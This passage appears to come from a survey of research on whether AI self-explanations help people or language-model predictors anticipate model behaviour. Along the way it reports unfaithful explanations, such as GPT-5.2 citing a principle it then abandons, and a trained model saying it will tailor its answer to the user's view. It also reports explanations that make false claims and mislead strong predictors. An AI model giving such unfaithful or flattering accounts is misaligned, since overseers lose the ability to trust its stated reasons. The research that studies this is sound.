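A format may help more when readers lack the facts they need. *eTracer* (2026) describes a system that links each sentence of an AI's answer to passages from its sources. In an experiment with 30 people, clicking on a sentence showed either nothing, only passages that supported it, or passages for and against it. The researchers tested performance by measuring how accurately people decided which sentences they could safely cite. This tested only how well people could check the answer, because the passages come from the sources and don't show how the model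 arrived at the sentence. Contradicting passages matter because readers who see only supporting ones can't tell that the sources disagree.

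## Can a language model take the place of the human participant?

Studies of how people read a model's self-explanations have mostly been too small to detect modest effects. The study in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, for example, could not distinguish a gain of two percentage points from chance. Some researchers therefore give the prediction task to a second language model. This predictor sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a related question. It does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The test is cheap, and other researchers can repeat it with the same predictor.

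### When the explanation gives the answer away

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used T5, a small language model, as the predictor. T5 had to predict the answer being explained, so an explanation could help just by stating that answer. One question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation was that they are likely to be exhausted. Anyone who read only the explanation would choose "exhaustion" from the list of options. The researchers call this leakage, and they estimated that it occurred in about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another.

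Hase and colleagues don't think that leakage makes an explanation bad, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. But they wanted to know whether explanations help in other ways too. They checked whether the predictor could get each answer from the explanation alone, and used this to sort the explanations into two groups. They then averaged the simulatability gains of the two groups:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain when the explanation leaks + gain when it does not)

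Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak. With those 80, the predictor gets 76 answers right instead of 56, a gain of 0.25. With the other 20, it gets nine right instead of 11, a gain of −0.10. The ordinary gain over all 100 is 0.18, but the adjusted score is 0.075.

Asking about a different question removes most of the problem. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader should then expect it to say that penguins can fly. The researchers measured two things:

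- precision = the share of related questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's real answer
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between those related questions

An explanation is more general if readers can apply it to a wider variety of questions. GPT-4's explanation for why it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca was that people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. But its answer to another question was that pork belly was not hard to find there. On yes/no questions, explanations from GPT-4 and an older model had a precision of only about 80%, and more plausible explanations were not more precise.

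Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers would have predicted the same answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

### A million predictions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made this comparison on a large scale. They measured the simulatability gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

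normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by six of a possible 20 percentage points. The same six-point rise from 60% would be a normalised gain of only 15%.

The researchers turned records from seven datasets into yes/no questions or similar choices, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. They paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features, which gave them 7,000 pairs of questions. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five models served as predictors, at least three of which were also among the 18. The predictors made about 1.26 million predictions in total, counting those with and without explanations.

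Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain varied widely by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit to 42.8% for diabetes.

Some explanations misled the predictors. For the ten models in the paper's main table of such cases, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the smallest models had the highest rates. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

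Not all of these failures are due to the explanation, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For one model, Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew its most common answer to every question would have had a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, which left plenty of room for better explanations.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the useful information could be produced from the question and answer alone. An explanation can therefore help a predictor even if it comes from a model with no inside information about the one being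 predicted.

### Mistakes from ordinary conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator to look for odd behaviour in models' replies to prompts taken mostly from real conversations. When the investigator found some, it edited the prompt in several ways to see what made the behaviour stop. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program and gave the wrong range for its random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

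Each experiment gave the researchers a question with a known answer, namely whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They gave these questions to Claude Opus 4.8 along with the original conversation. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools that read a model's internal activity:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about the activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of it.
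- A sparse autoencoder splits it into features, each with a short label.

None of the tools made the predictions more accurate. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after another model had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor as well as helping it. Their outputs usually referred to both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely to a causal link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link.

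Such tools have helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk shows up as a strange concept that isn't in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so finding the concept isn't enough.

### Training models to be predictable

If a predictor can score explanations automatically, researchers can also use the score to train models. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its reasoning let a predictor work out how the model would answer a changed version of the question.

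In one version, the prompt included a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the predictor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Training improved the predictor's score by about 35 points. One question asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last donut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. After training, the model wrote that eating it was inconsiderate but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

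In the other version, where a language model wrote closely related questions without hints, the score rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. Training with hints did not help with the ordinary questions, and training with the ordinary questions did not help with hints. Training with hints that an answer was right also barely helped with hints that an answer was wrong. Models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to describe their reasoning accurately in general.

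### Why the results differ

These three papers seem to disagree about whether explanations help a predictor, but their predictors started with different information. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a predictor without the explanation saw little more than the two questions and one answer. Karvonen and colleagues' predictor always had the whole conversation, including the model's full reply. It was also far more capable than the models it was predicting, so it may already have inferred most of what it could learn from the tools. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a similar pattern with written explanations, which raised the accuracy of a weaker predictor by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15.

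The kind of information in an explanation also affects how easily a predictor can use it. If a model's explanation attributes a heart disease diagnosis to the patient's age, a predictor can predict what the model would do for a younger patient. A list of concepts active in the model is harder to turn into a prediction.

The choice of questions also affects the size of the gain. Mayne and colleagues used short records in which a reason could mention the feature that changed. Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour. Hase and Potts kept only ordinary questions on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so the predictor couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. On two of their datasets, the reasoning of an untrained model improved the predictor's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

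A reported gain is specific to the combination of explanation, predictor and questions tested. In an additional experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific claims that were often false. A researcher who used only one predictor could have concluded either that the explanations helped or that they misled.

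### Does the stand-in behave like a person?

None of this would matter much for human understanding if the predictor's guesses resembled people's. Chen and colleagues found that, on yes/no questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person almost as well as two people agreed with each other. The average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.486 between a person and GPT-4 and 0.504 between two people. But the people had passed an exam and were following strict rules to say what the explanation logically implied, rather than what they thought the model would do.

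Agreement was much worse in the later study with volunteers. The language model's predictions matched the volunteers' about 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing. The volunteers correctly predicted GPT-4's answers 61% of the time without explanations and 63% with them, so GPT-4's actual answers matched the volunteers' predictions slightly more often than the language model's predictions did.

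The language models standing in for people also benefited much more from explanations, gaining 15 to 30 points while the volunteers gained two. The comparison isn't exact, because the language models predicted the answers of three models and the volunteers predicted only GPT-4's. The language models also had to judge whether they had enough information to predict an answer, so part of their improvement may come from guessing more often. Still, their gains would have been a very poor forecast of the volunteers' gain.

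A language model could still be a useful stand-in if it ranked explanations in the same order as people do. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested this in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* by adapting five earlier human studies for 14 language models. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Task in the human study | What the researchers compared | Average correlation |
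|---|---|---|
| Improving a health model's training data | Accuracy of the retrained model | 0.57 |
| Learning to predict blood alcohol | Accuracy on new cases | 0.71 |
| Judging incomes with an AI's help | Accuracy of the judgments | 0.67 |
| Choosing films | Stated interest in a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Responding to a refused loan | Willingness to make a change, against the size of the change | 0.51 |

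The overall average correlation was 0.65. This is encouraging, but the first three studies compared only three conditions each. Three items have only six possible orders, so a random order would have a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. On the first task, two of the Claude models had correlations of −0.5.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a ranking should survive even if the stand-in's scores are wrong. If *μ*ᵢ and *μ*ⱼ are people's average scores with two explanations, and *ε*ᵢ and *ε*ⱼ are the stand-in's errors in estimating them, the order is safe when

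|*ε*ᵢ − *ε*ⱼ| < |*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ|

In the original blood-alcohol study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones. A language model used in their place would still get the order right if it overestimated both scores by 20 points, but would reverse it if it overestimated only the causal score by three. The method is therefore best at finding large differences between very different explanations, whereas most differences in this field are small. Kenny and colleagues recommend using it to supplement studies with people rather than replace them.

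### Is the information in the text at all?

A language model standing in for people can also help researchers find out why people fail. Levy and colleagues found that readers did little better than chance at identifying which sentences in a chain of thought had influenced later ones. Either the readers missed the answer in the text or the text did not contain it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, gave a similar task to language models. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance that the model would reach its final answer:

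advantage = P(final answer, given the text including the step) − P(final answer, given the text before the step)

They estimated these probabilities by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, two steps look equally important in the written reasoning but had different effects on the chance of the model's final answer. At the first, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem wrongly, which made no difference. At the later step, it wrote that it might have put a point in the wrong place, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

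Steps that changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up about 2% of steps for the main model tested. Language models without special training were poor at finding them. The researchers then trained models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important. Of those steps, 55% to 60% really mattered in solutions with a wrong final answer, but only 8% to 16% did in solutions with a right one. Because of measurement error, even a perfect reader would have reached only about 60% and 70%, respectively.

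Du and colleagues note that the important steps may be easier to find in wrong solutions partly because the model often makes up an answer at the very end, and that step is easy to spot. Their study had no human readers, and they defined importance differently from Levy and colleagues. But if models trained for this task can't find the important steps in a correct solution, careless reading is probably not the only problem. If the text doesn't contain the information, reading more carefully would not help people much.

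### Reasoning that a weaker model can follow

People increasingly have to judge the reasoning of models that are better than they are at a task. A weak language model is a possible stand-in for them. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether two small models could finish a problem when given the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning. They repeated the test with longer and longer portions of the reasoning and averaged the results. If a small model solved 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the problems after each successive quarter of the reasoning, the score would be 50%.

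One study tested 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models, although the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and came first.

This score measures whether the reasoning helps someone solve the problem, not whether it helps them predict the behavior of the model that wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues also found that several of the models with the most useful reasoning, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, wrote long, repetitive text. A small model is an odd substitute for a person here because it processes all of that text, while a person may skip it, as people often did with explanations in the study by Spillner and colleagues.

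### What the stand-in leaves out

A predictor mainly tests whether an explanation contains information that a diligent reader could use. Its accuracy doesn't show whether people will read the explanation, how much effort they will put into applying it, or whether they will become overconfident, as the volunteers did with GPT-4.

People also bring their own beliefs to a task, and a language model's habits may differ from theirs. In the study with GPT-4's volunteers, the language models tended to expect the second question to get the same answer as the first. Explanations mostly reduced this tendency, especially when the first answer was wrong.

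A researcher could ask a model to play a loan officer, but it may not do so accurately. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared 30 people with GPT-4o acting as a participant and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that prevented the model from simulating people accurately. Asking one model the same question 100 times also differs from asking 100 people, because people vary in what they know and how closely they pay attention.

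The best use for a stand-in is therefore to screen explanations before a study with people. *ConSim* (2025), which used language models as substitute users, treats the results as an approximation that can justify human studies. Ruth's bank could give a predictor her form, the refusal and the message about her eight months in the job, then ask what would happen if she had been there for ten years. The predictor would probably expect an approval. The bank could then run its model and discover that the message was misleading.

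If the bank then wrote a truthful message about her postcode, a predictor might pass it easily. Ruth might still find the reason so absurd that she ignored it, or assume that her debts hadn't counted against her because the message didn't mention them. The bank would have to test the message on applicants to find out how they interpret it.
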